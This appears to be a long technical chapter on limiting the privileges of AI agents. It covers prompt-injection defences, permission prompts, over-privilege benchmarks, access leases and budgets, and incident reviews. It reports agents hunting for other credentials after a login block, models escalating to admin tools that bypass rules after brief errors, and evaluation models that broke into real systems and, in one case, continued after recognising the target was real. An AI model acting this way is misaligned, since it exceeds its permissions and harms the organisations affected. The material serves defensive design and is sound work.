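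CaMeL's tags can also miss indirect influence. Suppose a plan sets "urgent" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't, the value is still the "no" that the trusted plan wrote, but it now reveals that the email mentions no deadline. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models such flows mathematically and shows that correct labels guarantee that untrusted data cannot affect a trusted value. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, acknowledges that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted in such cases, and that its own version inherits the flaw.

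*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the design doesn't fit tasks in which the untrusted data specifies the actions, as the email does in Progent's main example. Progent can handle these by extending the policy during the task, but somebody then has to judge each extension.

CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before anything runs. In their example, a security team's agent may disconnect a computer from the network only after a specialist approves. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the agent tried to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long analysis. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a diagram of every path it could take and searches for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the privileged model receives a description of the path and can repair the plan. CaMeLoT can also check that something eventually happens, such as the agent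 closing every incident ticket it opens. Because it simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

### AgenTRIM and mandatory access control

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) starts by checking the agent's list of tools, which other defences usually assume is correct. Before deployment, the system searches the agent's code for tools and runs the agent to see what each one does. It then rewrites the tools' descriptions and labels each tool as low or high risk. In 500 test configurations, it missed 0.3% of the tools and listed none that did not exist.

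AgenTRIM keeps all low-risk tools available as long as the agent proposes only low-risk calls. When the agent proposes only high-risk calls, it gets only the tools it proposed to call, and a language model evaluates each call using a summary of the task's progress. On AgentDojo, AgenTRIM reduced the attack success rate from 24.3% to 2.3%. When there was no attack, task completion rose from 71.1% to 77.1%, perhaps because the summaries stopped the agent from repeating itself. The agent took about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much.

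Most of the remaining attacks were instructions to visit a particular website. AgenTRIM had labelled website visits as low risk because they only read data, although a web request can also send data out. Labelling them more carefully would have stopped many of these attacks. The judge provides a weaker guarantee than Progent's rules because a misleading tool result could influence the summary it relies on.

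Ji and colleagues' own defence, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which central rules apply to every program and the programs cannot change them. SEAgent labels tools, agents and databases, and draws a graph of how information moves between them. One of its rules is, in plain notation:

deny if information flows from an external, unfiltered source to a tool that writes or executes, and that tool's sensitivity is moderate or high

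Because the rule refers to labels instead of names, it also covers tools added later. It applies across agents too, so it can block a request that reaches the lock agent through the search agent. Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded in their tests and that the agent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected one. But SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches, instead of denying by default, so a wrong label or a forgotten rule can let through an action that should be blocked.

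These results don't give a reliable ranking. The main AgentDojo results for Progent and AgenTRIM both used GPT-4o agents, but attacks succeeded against the undefended agent 39.9% of the time in Shi and colleagues' test of Progent and 24.3% of the time in Betser and colleagues' test of AgenTRIM. A difference of one or two points between the defended agents means little with baselines this far apart.

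### Where enforcement fails

An enforcement point can only block what its policy forbids, and permitted actions can still do harm. Shi and colleagues give the example of a seller who manipulates an agent into preferring the seller's product among several valid options. The purchase is within the agent's permissions, so rules about tools and the arguments passed to them can't block it. Such rules also can't block a payment to an approved supplier for goods that never arrived.

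Policies also contain errors. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that a mistake can create a vulnerability or break something the agent needs. When users complain about a broken function, a busy administrator may allow far more access than the repair requires.

Agents that operate a screen are especially hard to check. The effect of a call such as "pay $400 to Acme" is clear from the call itself, but "click at position 412, 630" could save a draft or send it, depending on what is on the screen. Progent's current version doesn't handle such actions. Shi and colleagues suggest limiting clicks to the part of the screen that belongs to a permitted application. That would keep an agent out of a banking app, but it wouldn't distinguish "save" from "send" within an email app. If the service also offers ordinary tool calls, the designer should probably use those and use the screen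 only for tasks that have no alternative.

The enforcement software can be faulty too. Ji and colleagues found a fault in IsolateGPT, a system that keeps each tool in a separate compartment and is meant to flag any call outside the plan. IsolateGPT ran some intermediate steps in an extra compartment that lacked detailed permission checks. When a document containing malicious instructions reached that compartment, it opened the front door, and the system did not flag the call.

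As with sensors, several layers reduce this risk only if they fail for different reasons. If two layers rely on the same list of private repositories and a repository is missing from it, every call that exposes that repository gets past both.

The designer also has to decide what happens when the enforcement point stops responding. A payment agent should make no payments until the enforcement point is working again, since a late payment is usually easier to put right than a wrong one. A moving robot's wheel driver needs its own timer that applies the brakes when valid commands stop arriving, because rejecting new commands may leave the wheels following the last one.

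## Granting and withdrawing access during a task

An agent's needs can change during a task, as they do when a coding assistant fixes a build, so an enforcement point can obstruct the work even when it applies its policy correctly. Fixed permissions either grant everything the agent might need from the start or stop it partway through.

Suppose an assistant handles 20 requests in a 40-hour week. Eighteen require only read access, and two require write access for ten minutes each. A fixed grant that covers every request gives the assistant write access for 2,400 minutes when it needs 20. A fixed read-only grant makes two requests fail each week.

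### Answering a request for more access

Designers have four main ways to deal with changing needs, and most systems combine them.

| Option | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a person | Rare requests with serious consequences | People stop reading when there are many prompts |
| Automatic grant within preset bounds | Frequent requests that can do little or reversible damage | Nobody notices if the bounds are wrong |
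| Lease | Access that only part of a task needs | It can expire in the middle of an operation |
| Refusal | Actions and combinations the agent must never have | The agent may fail or look for a way around |

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose coding agents can, by default, read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They need the user's approval to write anywhere else or to submit a computing job. The designers added the rule about other folders because an agent could otherwise change its own permissions by editing its configuration.

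An agent that is denied access may look for another way to get it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Anthropic's system now gives the agent a reason for each refusal and tells it to find a safer approach, not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks a person.

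Users also need a way to specify what a refusal covers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends separate options for rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. A user who refuses a command that deletes a folder could then indicate whether the agent should try a different command or leave the folder alone.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many people take such figures as proof that users approve prompts without reading them.

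A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers approve access requests without reading them, because most requests may deserve approval. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a reviewer who reads everything and makes no mistakes approves 99%, while one who approves without reading approves 100%. The share of dangerous requests that reviewers refuse is a better measure, but calculating it requires requests for which the right answer is known.

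In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

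This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate. The exact figure may not apply to ordinary work, since the testers had no code of their own to lose. Some of the decline could also come from testers who click quickly and so reach 50 prompts sooner. Anthropic used the study to justify replacing manual approval with its own automatic check, so an independent replication would be valuable.

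Users had trouble judging permission requests before AI agents existed. Android used to list an app's permissions when the user installed it. In a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, 17% of participants paid attention to the list during an installation, and only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Salerno and colleagues also cite later Android research in which people's preferences depended on the context of a request. An agent's requests are harder to judge than an app's because the user has to work out what a command does and whether it fits the task.

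Many permission prompts don't give users the information they need to decide whether to approve an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. The user would have something to check if the prompt listed the files the command would change.

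Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review would not catch a command that read a secret key, because the finished code may show no trace of it. The sample was not representative, and the developers self-reported their habits.

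Approving requests without close review can also be part of a deliberate way of supervising. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. But Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only show that the user is tired. A system that learned "always allow" from 30 hurried clicks would keep granting access based on approvals the user gave without paying attention.

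### Letting software approve routine requests

Anthropic's auto mode, which it made the default for several Claude Code plans in August 2026, approves most actions without asking the user. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a further check, partly because version control lets the user undo edits. A language model checks every other action, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. This prevents the agent from arguing for a dangerous action and keeps text planted in tool results away from the model doing the checking.

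A fast check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one reconsiders them. In Anthropic's March tests, the two checks blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees. They missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) does not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Leases and preset bounds don't solve this problem, since they also depend on someone's interpretation of what the task includes.

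In the August study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, while the testers blocked 13.6%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and the testers refused only six that it allowed. These commands were clearly dangerous, so auto mode may miss more in ambiguous cases.

Inside Anthropic, a user asked an agent for read-only access to billing data, and auto mode blocked the agent when it tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A fixed rule that forbids agents from assigning administrator roles would also have blocked this, without relying on a model's judgement. It makes sense to use fixed rules for such clear-cut cases and the model for those that rules cannot describe.

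Users can also write their own rules, but these may not help much. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules the participants wrote blocked fewer overreaching actions than approval of each action or automated review did. In Claude Code, 43% of users had allowed whole programming-language interpreters, which permits nearly any command, though auto mode does not apply these rules.

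### Whether a person should always be involved

At a US government technology event in October 2026, two officials disagreed about whether AI agents need constant human involvement (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given staff cuts and limited contract support. He preferred to restrict agents' privileges, monitor the agents continuously and have them report back.

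Involving a person in every access decision is useful because they may know things the system doesn't, such as that a colleague is still using an apparently abandoned server, and because somebody remains answerable for the decision. But people have limited attention. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and each takes 20 seconds to judge properly, the reviewer spends about 67 minutes a day on them. A reviewer who skims the prompts takes less time but provides little protection.

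The evidence on prompts favours Rojas for routine actions, because a person who has approved 50 harmless commands is a poor safeguard against a harmful one. But it doesn't support removing people from decisions about large payments, production systems or the release of private data. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Fewer prompts should also make it easier to read the important ones.

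People may be better at reviewing plans than individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. The comparison is imperfect, since a user can reject a safe plan because another approach would be better, but it suggests that people engage more when they can see what a series of actions is meant to achieve.

### ToolPrivBench

A system that grants access on request works better if agents request no more than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a benchmark, ToolPrivBench, to test whether agents do this. It contains 544 scenarios in areas such as databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. Each gives the agent a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones.

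Every tool can complete the task by itself. Yang and colleagues had two language models check this, and then human reviewers discarded unsuitable cases. An agent that picks a powerful tool therefore can't justify the choice by saying the others were inadequate.

The agent has up to five turns. The first call to each lower-privilege tool fails with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a brief service outage. A second call succeeds. The higher-privilege tools always work on the first call. Yang and colleagues count a scenario as over-privileged if the agent uses a higher-privilege tool before it has tried all three lower-privilege ones.

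Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The models were especially likely to use administrator access or bypass a safety check, and less likely to choose a tool that affected more users or systems than necessary.

Most uses of an unnecessarily powerful tool came after a weaker tool had failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In one case, a small Qwen model had to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool returned an error stating that the service was momentarily unavailable, with an instruction to retry. Instead of retrying, the model used an administrative tool that bypassed all the enrolment rules.

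Real services often fail. A designer who tests an agent only when everything works may conclude that it tends to choose narrow tools, then find that it requests administrator access during the first outage.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did little to help. Yang and colleagues applied a method called AgentAlign to two small models and measured both kinds of behaviour:

| Model | Harm score before and after | Over-privileged scenarios before and after |
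|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 67.4 → 10.5 | 68.8% → 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9 → 6.7 | 50.4% → 60.7% |

A lower harm score means that the model helps less with harmful tasks. The training worked well for that, but Qwen2.5-7B became more likely to use excessive privileges. This is plausible because a request to enroll a student is harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse it.

Instructing models to use the least powerful tool reduced over-privileged choices, but was less effective after tool calls failed. Training models directly on tool choice worked better. The training gave a reward of 1 for completing a task with only the weaker tools and −1 for using a powerful tool too early. It reduced over-privileged choices to 27.0% for Qwen3-8B and to 18.9% for a smaller model that reasons before it acts. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics fell by at most about two points.

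The training scenarios used the same pattern as the test, with weaker tools that failed once and then worked. The models may therefore have partly learned to expect a second call to succeed. The test also doesn't measure whether an agent keeps retrying a service that is down for the day, which would be a problem too.

The results come from simulated tools, short tasks and small sets of interchangeable options, whereas in most real tasks the narrow tool can do only part of the work. A separate benchmark, *FORTIS* (2026), also found over-privilege across model families without any attack. Neither the original test nor a partial repetition in October 2026 included newer models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The best models of early 2026 had low rates, which gives some reason to expect their successors to do well, but designers should still test the model they use.

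### Showing agents the privilege of each tool

The October test, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran all 544 scenarios on eight models. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues labelled each tool's description with its class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They compared this label with an instruction to follow least privilege, with the label and instruction together, and with an irrelevant label giving the tool's typical response time.

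These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model that completed the most scenarios safely when it had both the labels and the instruction, apart from GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.1-8B, which already did so in at least half of scenarios without help:

| Information given to the agent | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Completed the task without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
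| Irrelevant label | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege label | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Label and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The label alone mainly delayed the model's use of powerful tools, as it did for most models. In one scenario, the model had to publish an article. Without the label, it tried one ordinary tool, received an error and switched to a powerful one. With only the label, it tried all three ordinary tools once before switching. It retried the first tool only when it had both the label and the instruction, and the retry worked.

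The original benchmark would count this as a success because the agent tried every weaker tool first. But a second call to any of them would have worked, so the agent used authority it didn't need. Designers should measure both how often an agent completes the task safely and how often it escalates too early.

A model can have a low rate of over-privilege and still leave much of its work unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never escalated early, but without extra information it completed only 19.9% of scenarios. It often tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This is reasonable if a user is available to answer, though a retry would have been better.

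Some results depended heavily on the test's set-up. Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 55.9% in the original benchmark but 12.9% in the October test, where, after an error, it often called a tool that did not exist. The rates for GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were much closer between the two tests.

The cost labels don't have to be perfect. In a smaller test with two Qwen models, most of the benefit remained after 30% of the costs were replaced with random values. But an attacker who can write a tool's description could give a dangerous tool a low cost, so the labels have to come from a source that outsiders can't edit.

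### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson also proposed a way to put a price on privileges and enforce it. Elastic least privilege, which Parkinson and colleagues presented in October 2026, has five parts:

- Baseline: the permissions the agent always holds.
- Envelope: the most it can obtain unless the owner changes the policy.
- Ceiling: combinations of permissions that it must never hold.
- Lease: a time limit on every permission above the baseline.
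- Budget: a supply of units that the agent spends while it holds extra permissions, and that refills over time.

A component outside the model issues the permissions and calculates their cost. The model can see the cost before it chooses a tool, and it can return a permission early to stop its cost from accumulating.

The cost of a permission depends partly on its power. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The cost also depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination, for which they use the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. If φ is the fraction of these properties that the session has, the multiplier is

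s = 1 / (1 − φ),

and the basic cost per minute is the weight times s. A write permission then costs:

| Dangerous properties in the session | φ | Multiplier s | Cost of a write permission per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 1/3 | 1.5 | 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 |
| Two of three | 2/3 | 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Three of three | 1 | No finite value | Refused |

The count includes any property that the new permission would add. A larger budget can't allow the third property, because the system checks the ceiling before it checks the budget.

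Adding a property also raises the cost of every permission the agent already holds beyond its baseline. In the build-fix example, reading the code of a public repository costs 1.5 units per minute. Write access adds a way to communicate externally, so the multiplier rises to 3 and the two permissions together cost 3 × (1 + 3) = 12. Write access therefore adds 10.5 units per minute, which gives the agent a reason to finish its diagnosis before requesting that access.

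Repeated requests temporarily carry a surcharge, which brings the combined rate for the read and write permissions to about 14 units per minute. An agent that reads for six minutes and then reads and writes for six more uses 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Holding both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would use 240.

The maximum lease also depends on the weight. In the example, an agent can hold a read permission for 60 minutes and a write permission for 20 before it has to ask again. If the budget runs out earlier, the system withdraws all permissions above the baseline. If the agent requests a permission that is within its envelope but exceeds its remaining budget, the request goes to the owner.

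The budget limits what an attacker can collect. In Parkinson and colleagues' simulated attack, the agent requests access to one private repository per minute. By the eighth repository, the surcharge has raised the total cost from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute, and a ninth would exceed the budget. The owner then receives one message listing 22 repositories that an agent is asking to read so it can summarise some public issues. That message looks much more suspicious than any of the 22 requests would separately.

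Elastic least privilege is an untested proposal, and the build-fix example assumes the agent responds sensibly to its budget. A real model might ignore the budget, or save units by leaving the task unfinished. The label experiment makes the idea more plausible, but the experiment had no budget and enforced nothing.

Some guarantees would hold even if the model ignored how many units each permission uses. With a full budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 per minute, an agent can use at most 600 + 60 × 5 = 900 units in an hour unless the owner adds more. At 9 units per minute, that is enough for a total of 100 minutes of write permissions. The budget limits how much access the agent holds and for how long, but the agent could still leak a file in the first second. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend forbidding actions whose harm is irreversible, or requiring approval for each use.

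The guarantees also hold only if every route to a resource goes through the component that issues permissions, and if that component labels dangerous properties correctly. An attacker can still waste the budget to block legitimate work. Seeing how much of the budget each permission uses may also help the attacker, because a large amount suggests that a repository contains something sensitive.

### Passing permissions to sub-agents

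An agent that delegates part of its task should pass on only the permissions that part requires, and never more than it holds itself:

permissions(sub-agent) ⊆ permissions(parent) ∩ needs(subtask).

For the build fix, a sub-agent that looks for the error needs to read the log and perhaps the code. It doesn't need to write to the branch or open a pull request, even though the main agent does. Its permissions should end when it returns its answer.

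The same rule applies when a person delegates to an agent. Rojas said he would not want to give an agent his own privileges. Michael Scott, security chief at the data company Immuta, makes a similar argument in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. He trusts agents less than the employees they work for, because an agent may use a permission in ways nobody anticipated.

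Scott also warns that a chain of agents can make it impossible to find out who authorised an action. Each grant should therefore record the original user and task, and every agent that passed it on.

When a main agent delegates a task, its instructions appear where the sub-agent would normally see a user's request. A check that looks only at the sub-agent's conversation may therefore mistake an unauthorised task for the user's request. To prevent this, Anthropic checks the task when the main agent hands it over and can refuse it then. It also reviews the sub-agent's actions before the main agent gets the result, in case planted text took over the sub-agent while it worked.

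Limits on the main agent must also cover its sub-agents. If each of ten sub-agents had its own budget of 600 units, an agent could obtain 6,000 units by splitting its work. It could also split a dangerous combination of actions, with one sub-agent reading private code and passing it to another that can publish. Parkinson and colleagues therefore make sub-agents share their parent's budget and inherit its session's properties. This can block some harmless divisions of work, because a sub-agent may inherit a restriction from data it never received.

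### Withdrawing access

Access can end because a lease expires, the agent returns the permission, the budget runs out or a person withdraws it. The system must be able to withdraw access without the agent's cooperation, since an agent that has gone wrong may not give it up. Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal said at the October event that staff responsible for an agent need a "kill switch".

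Withdrawing an agent's access rarely takes effect immediately. A service may have cached an earlier check that the agent's token was valid, and requests already under way may still finish. If withdrawal takes 30 seconds and the agent makes two calls per second, it can make another 60 calls. GitHub can issue tokens for selected repositories that expire after an hour, so an agent that needs one for six minutes could keep using it for another 54. To end access sooner, the system has to revoke the token or route the agent's calls through a proxy that stops forwarding them.

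Ending access at the wrong moment can do damage. If an agent loses write access halfway through a database update, some records may have the new format and others the old one. The system should let the agent renew its time-limited access before it starts such an operation, or have the database apply either the whole update or none of it.

Withdrawing a permission prevents further use but doesn't reverse earlier use. A file the agent deleted stays deleted unless there is a backup. Information is even harder to take back, because the agent may have copied it into its context, its memory, a message to another agent or a file on an outside server.

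Discarding the agent's context removes one copy of what it read, and the operator can search the memory and files under their control for others. If the agent read a password, the owner can change it and make any remaining copy useless. There is no similar remedy for a medical record or an unreleased product plan. The system therefore has to decide before the first read whether an agent may see such information, and keep the agent's outward channels restricted for as long as it can reach a copy.

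## Testing the restrictions and learning from failures

A design that looks correct can still let the agent bypass its restrictions, because somebody chose a wrong setting or overlooked a service that the agent can reach. The designer therefore has to test the finished system as well as the policy.

### Five checks on a finished design

1. Compare the permissions the agent holds with those it has used.
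2. Attempt forbidden actions from inside the agent's environment.
3. Remove permissions one at a time and rerun the tasks.
4. Run the tasks with hostile inputs, such as planted instructions.
5. Repeat the other checks after every change of model, tool or task.

For the first check, the tester should get the list of permissions from the services that grant them rather than from the policy file, which records only what somebody meant to grant.

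In the second check, an ordinary script rather than the model should attempt the forbidden actions. If the tester asks the coding assistant to delete a repository and the model declines, the tester still doesn't know whether the assistant's token allows deletion. The script runs in the assistant's sandbox with the assistant's credentials and tries to read a marker file in a private repository, contact a server that the tester controls, and edit the assistant's own policy. It should also make a few permitted calls, because a broken connection would also make every forbidden call fail.

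The tester then looks for each refusal in the log. Surapani and colleagues provide a good model for this by tracing one denied call from the user's instruction through the enforcement point to the audit record. They also list limiting the combined effect of many permitted calls among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation. The script should therefore also try sequences of calls, such as reading a private file and posting its contents publicly several calls later.

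Removing permissions shows which ones the tasks need and can also expose a hidden route. Suppose the tester removes the assistant's permission to write to repository A, but the assistant's fix still appears there. The assistant may have changed a file that makes the build service write to A with its own credentials. Finding that route matters more than removing one unnecessary permission. As with sensors, the tester should repeat the test after each removal, in case two permissions can replace each other.

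### Measures for comparing designs

In this invented example, a tester compares three versions of the coding assistant on 50 ordinary tasks and 40 hostile runs (tasks with a planted instruction). One version has broad access, one has narrowed access, and one refuses every call. The same policy defines which actions are forbidden for all three, but nothing enforces it in the broad-access version.

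| Measure | Calculation | Broad access | Narrowed access | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused permissions | Never used ÷ granted | 68/80 = 85% | 4/16 = 25% | None granted |
| Violation rate | Hostile runs in which a forbidden action succeeded ÷ hostile runs | 16/40 = 40% | 2/40 = 5% | 0/40 = 0% |
| False-refusal rate | Legitimate calls refused ÷ legitimate calls | 0/400 = 0% | 12/400 = 3% | 100% |
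| Task completion | Ordinary tasks completed ÷ ordinary tasks | 45/50 = 90% | 43/50 = 86% | 0/50 = 0% |
| Added delay | Average extra time per ordinary task | None | 8 seconds | No task finishes |
| Approvals per task | Requests to a person ÷ ordinary tasks | 0 | 20/50 = 0.4 | 0 |
| Safe completion | Hostile runs with the user's task done and no violation ÷ hostile runs | 22/40 = 55% | 34/40 = 85% | 0/40 = 0% |

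The assistant that refuses everything looks best if violation rate is the only measure. Tsai and Bagdasarian's fixed policy against every change had the same flaw, because the agent completed no tasks under it. Safe completion is a better single score because an assistant can earn it only by completing tasks. It doesn't show the burden on users, though, so a report on a design should give the other measures too.

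The violation rate also depends on both how often the model attempts forbidden calls and how often the enforcement fails to block them. Suppose the narrowed assistant attempted 20 forbidden calls in its 40 hostile runs, and two succeeded. The rate is 5% per run but 10% per attempt. A new model that resists planted text better would lower the per-run rate even if the enforcement had not improved, so the tester should report both rates.

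Splitting the delay by source helps the tester see what to fix. If a person takes 15 seconds to answer each of the 20 approval requests, the waiting totals 300 seconds, or an average of 6 seconds per task. The automatic checks add the other 2 seconds, so making them faster would save little time.

Small tests give only rough estimates. With two violations in 40 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true violation rate is about 0.6% to 17%. The difference between 45 and 43 completed tasks could easily be due to chance.

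### What a clean test proves

Suppose the designer fixes the fault behind the two violations and then sees none in 300 new runs. If the true violation rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

After n clean runs, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/n. An assistant that passes 300 test runs without a violation could therefore still commit about 100 violations in 10,000 runs, though the true number may be zero. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

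The runs also have to be independent. If the tester runs ten tasks 30 times each and the assistant always behaves the same way on a given task, the 300 runs provide only ten independent observations. The upper bound is then about 26%.

Serious failures can be far rarer than 1%. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), models gained access to real organisations' systems in six of the 141,006 evaluation runs the company reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 300 runs would have had only about a 1.3% chance of including any of the six.

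The bound applies only to inputs like the ones in the test. A real attacker can see which planted instructions fail and write better ones, so 300 clean runs give no estimate of how often that attacker would succeed. Skilled testers who know the design and can adapt their attempts provide better evidence, especially if they report how many attempts they made.

The designer can check the program that issues permissions without relying on samples. Parkinson and colleagues propose bounded model checking, in which software explores every sequence of requests up to a set length and either confirms that none breaks a rule or returns one that does. This would cover an attacker who adapts, but only within the length limit and only for requests that go through the program. It would miss an open network connection that nobody included in the model.

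### How common over-privilege is

Three often-cited figures suggest that over-privilege is normal, but each measures something different.

In *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) analysed 447,238 GitHub workflows from 213,854 repositories. A workflow is a set of automated steps, such as building and testing the code after a change. They classed 99.8% of the workflows as over-privileged because these had read and write access to the repository instead of read-only access. In their view, an automated build system should be able to read the code and publish the result, but for most purposes it does not need to change the code.

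At the time, GitHub gave every workflow write access by default, even one triggered by a comment. GitLab's equivalent service did not. So the 99.8% figure mainly shows that almost nobody changes a default, which is a strong argument for making the default narrow. It is weaker evidence of what developers would choose if they had to decide.

The security company Legit Security later found that 86% of workflows did not limit their token's permissions, according to Help Net Security's *Most GitHub Actions workflows are insecure in some way*. The two percentages don't show a trend, because a workflow that sets no limit doesn't necessarily have write access.

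The second figure is that cloud identities (the accounts of people and programs) used only 1% of their permissions. Parkinson and colleagues take it from a 2023 Microsoft report on cloud permissions, which Microsoft publicised alongside new features of its access-management product. The percentage depends heavily on how one counts permissions. If an account has a role that covers 5,000 operations and uses 50 of them, it uses 1% of its permissions, even though an administrator granted them all in a single decision. Replacing that role with a narrower one could remove most of the excess.

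The third comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, who scanned the source code of 2,562 applications that connect language models to tools through the Model Context Protocol. They searched for operations that could affect security:

| Type of operation | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Network, such as contacting a website | 1,438 | 56% |
| System, such as starting another program | 1,237 | 48% |
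| File, such as reading or writing a document | 613 | 24% |
| Memory, such as sharing data between programs | 25 | 1% |

These figures count what the code can call, so they don't directly measure over-privilege. An application that fetches the weather, for example, has to use the network. But Li and colleagues point out that these applications usually run on the user's own computer with few barriers around them. The 76% without file operations can therefore often read the user's files, even though their own code doesn't seem to use that access. The true share without file operations is probably lower, because the scan skipped outside libraries, which some applications may use to handle files.

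Like any log of past use, the three figures miss rare needs, so they do not show how much access could safely be removed. A 90-day audit would list an accounting agent's permission to close the books as unused, although the agent needs it once a year.

The reviewer should ask what event would require the permission, then stage that event in a test. If the agent needs the permission, a lease that starts when the event occurs often works better than permanent access. But some emergency permissions, such as a robot's permission to cut power to its own motors, must be available immediately, so a lease that depends on a network connection would be dangerous for them.

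### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability by having them break into simulated systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In the three incidents it reported in July 2026, the models were using test environments from Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company knew about had left the connection open.

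Three models went onto the internet and accessed the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another case, Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

The earliest incidents dated from April, and nobody noticed them until late July. Anthropic started reviewing its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had found all three incidents by the next day. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had detected anything.

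The prompt probably made matters worse. Because it ruled out internet access, the models tended to mistake real systems for part of the exercise. They also responded differently to evidence that the systems were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued, Mythos 5 considered the possibility but wrongly dismissed it, and a newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic finds this encouraging but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

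Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It has an interest in that reading, and Opus 4.7's behaviour fits it less well than the rest. Under either reading, the lesson for design is to test access restrictions before the first run, since an attempt to connect to the internet from inside would have exposed the mistake. Anthropic lists such validation and real-time monitoring among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. It has promised broader monitoring, better tools for investigation and stricter checks on its suppliers.

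### OpenAI's shared package store

OpenAI's incident began with a connection that the designers had opened on purpose. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in its research environment sometimes needed to install software. They had to get it through an internal package store, which could fetch software from the internet, rather than download it directly. OpenAI gave many of the agents the same credential for this store, although many of the agents' environments were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

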